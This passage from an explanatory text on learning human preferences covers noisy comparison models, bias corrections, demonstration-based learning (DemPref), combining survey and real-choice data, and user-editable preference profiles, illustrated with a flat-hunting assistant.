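
If people can reply "About Equal", as in the robot experiments, the response model has to include that reply. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use this formula:

probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + utility of A − utility of B))

Here δ is the smallest difference in utility that people are assumed to notice. Swapping A and B in the formula gives the probability of choosing A, and the remaining probability goes to "About Equal". For our two flats, B's utility is higher by 1. If δ is also 1, the renter picks B 50% of the time, A 12% and "About Equal" 38%. Without the "About Equal" option, the renter would pick A, the worse flat, 27% of the time.

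In the kidney studies, some people declined to choose even when the options differed a lot. An assistant could therefore offer "I can't tell from this description" as a separate reply from "about equal". This would distinguish renters who need more information from those who have already given a useful answer by calling the flats equal. But either reply also gives people an easy way to avoid a difficult trade-off.

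Repeated questions measure how noisy the answers are, because the calculation used for the kidney answers also works in reverse. If someone contradicts themselves on a share d of repeated pairs, the probability p that they give their usual answer is

p = (1 + √(1 − 2d)) / 2

A renter who contradicts themselves on two out of ten repeated pairs has a d of 0.2, so p is about 0.89. Ten pairs give only a rough estimate, and a renter who remembers their first answers will look more consistent than they are. The assistant can reduce the effect of memory by waiting a day before repeating the pairs and swapping the positions of the flats.

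Once researchers know about a regular error, they can put it in the response model. For example, if some people favour whichever flat is on the left, the model can add a bonus b to that flat's utility:

probability of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^−(utility of B − utility of A + b)), when B is on the left

When B is on the right, the model subtracts b instead. If the assistant randomizes the positions, it can estimate b along with the weights and stop mistaking the habit for a preference.

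A similar correction works for anchoring. If an opening price pulls answers a fraction a of the way towards it, then

true value = (stated value − a × opening price) / (1 − a)

If the pull is 30% and the opening price is $20, the assistant can correct a stated value of $16.50 per minute of commuting to the true $15. But it has to know how strong the pull is. In the Spanish health survey, the pull ranged from 29% to 43%. If the assistant assumes 29% when the true pull is 43%, an opening price of $30 leads to a corrected estimate of about $18 instead of $15. Researchers can measure the average pull by giving people different opening prices at random, but the assistant can't tell from one short interview how strongly it affects a particular renter.

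### Starting from a demonstration

Learning from comparisons alone is slow, and a demonstration can reveal much more at once. Someone who steers a robot arm around an obstacle shows roughly how low they want it to move and how close to the obstacle. But many people find robots hard to steer, and they may not want the robot to copy them. Bıyık and colleagues cite research suggesting that people want self-driving cars to drive more cautiously than they do.

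Their method, DemPref, starts with demonstrations and then refines the result with comparisons. It treats a demonstration as a noisy choice from everything the person could have shown:

P(demonstration | w) ∝ e^(β × utility of the demonstration under w)

The number β expresses how closely the demonstration reflects what the person wants. If it is zero, the demonstration reveals nothing. The robot uses this formula to form its starting belief about the weights w:

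starting belief(w) ∝ P(w) × P(demonstration | w)

It then updates this belief after each comparison, using Bayes' rule as before.

A flat-hunting assistant could treat the renter's last lease as a demonstration. Suppose the renter took flat B when flat A was the only alternative, and the assistant initially assigns equal probability to the renter being the commute-hater or the saver. With β at 1, the lease raises the probability that the renter is the commute-hater to 73%. With β at 0.2, which might suit someone who had to move within a week, the probability rises only to 55%.

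Bıyık and colleagues argue that the demonstration should come before the comparison questions. It provides the same information at any point, but seeing it first helps the robot choose better questions. In simulations, a robot that began with one demonstration learned as much from 10 comparisons as a robot without one learned from 20 to 35, depending on the task. The robot arm learned more slowly with three demonstrations than with one. Good demonstrations are hard to give on that task, and the poor ones made the robot too confident in the wrong weights.

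The researchers also had 15 people train a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it twice, once with five demonstrations and once with DemPref, using one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They then watched how the robot performed after each kind of training in a changed setting. People thought the robot did the task better when trained with DemPref, and they preferred DemPref for future use (p < 0.05 for both). After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often didn't try to reach the goal, because it had learned to give too much weight to avoiding the block.

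People did not find DemPref easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to produce each comparison. It chose the comparisons by volume removal, and information gain might have worked better. The comparisons helped to correct for poor steering, but people still judged what they saw on the spot, without living with the robot.

### Combining answers with real choices

Real choices show what people do, but only with options that exist. Hypothetical choices can include new options and separate features that usually go together, such as a central location and a high rent. Researchers can use both kinds of choices to estimate one set of weights for the features, but they have to allow for different amounts of noise in each kind.

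As the first example with two flats showed, the size of the weights reflects how consistently someone chooses. If people choose more consistently in a survey than in real life, the survey will seem to give larger weights even when their preferences are the same. Real choices keep the usual logistic formula, and a separate scale parameter s adjusts it for the survey:

probability of choosing B in the survey = 1 / (1 + e^−s(utility of B − utility of A))

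For our two flats, the probability of choosing B in real life is 73%. In a survey it would be 88% if s is 2, and 62% if s is 0.5. The utilities are the same in all three cases.

Alsaleh, Farooq and Patterson (2026), in *Mobility Behaviour of Immigrants in Canada*, used this method to study how people choose between cars, public transport and other ways of travelling. They combined more than 80,000 trip observations from the phones of 100 people with about 620 hypothetical scenarios, which included electric forms of transport that did not appear in the trip data. According to the combined model, people had no built-in dislike of these new options and judged them on features such as time and cost. The model correctly predicted 80% to 82% of choices that were not used to fit it. This accuracy doesn't show how well it would predict real use of the new options, because the data included no real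 trips that used them.

The scale parameter corrects for noise but not for bias. It multiplies every weight in the survey by the same number, so their ratios don't change. Suppose a balcony is worth $60 a month to renters, but in surveys they act as if it were worth $72.60. No value of s can turn one figure into the other. A model that forces both kinds of data to share the same weights will estimate a value between the two, depending on how much data of each kind it has. The analyst can give the balcony a separate weight in the survey data, but then the survey no longer helps estimate what renters would really pay for one.

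Haghani and colleagues report that surveys often measure trade-offs between features roughly correctly but are worse at predicting how many people will buy something at all. Data on people's real choices can correct those purchase predictions. In a study of smoking, this kind of correction changed the forecasts substantially.

*Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) offers a different solution, which doesn't assume that people use the same utility function in surveys and in life. Suppose researchers want to know how many renters would take a flat if it were closer to work. They can't just compare renters who were offered near and distant flats, because the two groups may have different tastes. Instead, they compare renters who gave the same survey answers, see how real choices vary with distance among them, and average the results over all renters:

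predicted share at distance x = average over survey answers of (share who really choose the flat, given x and those answers)

The answers can be biased in an unknown way, as long as they contain enough information to distinguish people whose tastes differ. If everyone overstates by 21%, researchers can still group the renters who say $72.60 and examine their real choices. The method needs answers and real choices from the same people. If these come from separate groups, researchers can calculate only a range of possible results.

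### Letting people correct the result

A system may learn the wrong lesson from an honest choice. Someone who picks one film over another may like its humour, its director or its short length, and the system doesn't know which of these mattered. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) let people see the system's explanation and change it.

The method first has a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs. The model groups these reasons into a small number of named dimensions, such as emotional depth or action intensity for films, and judges how options compare on each one. The software then finds the matching directions in the 4,096 numbers that it uses to represent an option. This lets it describe a person's preferences with ten named weights instead of 4,096 weights.

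After each choice, the system displays three guesses about what the person likes. In one version, the person confirms or removes each guess. In another, they can change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The system then looks for the weights w that minimise

misfit to the choices + (λ / 2) × |w|² + (k / 2) × |w − weights suggested by the edits|²

The middle term discourages extreme weights. The last one keeps the result close to what the person said, and k controls how closely.

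Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Everyone made 20 choices. The table shows how much each step changed the accuracy of predictions about choices that the system had not used:

| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding the option to confirm or remove guesses | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
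| Adding the five-step scale instead | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the gains were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. Most of the improvement came from using sensible dimensions, before anyone edited anything. Edits helped most when the system had only a few choices to learn from, and they worked best when it gave them little weight.

People preferred the edited profiles in every case, including the one where editing did not improve the predictions. In that case, people confirmed or removed guesses about films, then rated the resulting summary clearly better than the unedited one. They may simply have recognised statements they had just approved. In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, people also expected too much of agents they had instructed themselves. A user's approval of a profile therefore doesn't prove that it is accurate.

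The choices the system had to predict were also hypothetical, since nobody had to watch the film they picked. Editing a profile can correct a misunderstanding about why someone gave an answer, but a person who overstates how much they like serious films may confirm that overstatement when they edit the profile.

Editing could still be useful to the renter if the assistant describes what the weights imply. "You care a lot about commuting" is hard to correct, but "You would pay $1,000 a month more to save 25 minutes" is much easier because a renter who would pay only $500 would probably notice the error.

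### What the repairs can't reach

Real consequences give people a reason to report their preferences honestly, but they can't create a preference that someone hasn't formed. A first-time buyer of hiking boots who may receive a pair still doesn't know how deep the tread should be. Certainty ratings can reveal the problem if the buyer admits to being unsure. Examples or explanations may then help, but they risk steering the answer.

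People can sometimes try an unfamiliar option before they answer questions about it. Haghani and colleagues suggest asking people about self-driving cars just after a test drive, and comparing their answers with those of people who haven't had one. A renter could likewise try the 40-minute commute on a weekday morning.

Some choices can't be rehearsed this way. Researchers can't make the kidney questions count by giving an organ to whichever patient a respondent picks, and most respondents will never make such a decision, so there are no real choices to combine with their answers. Everyday choices can pose the same problem. A couple expecting their first child can say honestly, consistently and confidently how much they would pay for a second bedroom. But their past leases reflect life without children, and a weekend in a larger flat won't show them what it is like to live there with a baby.
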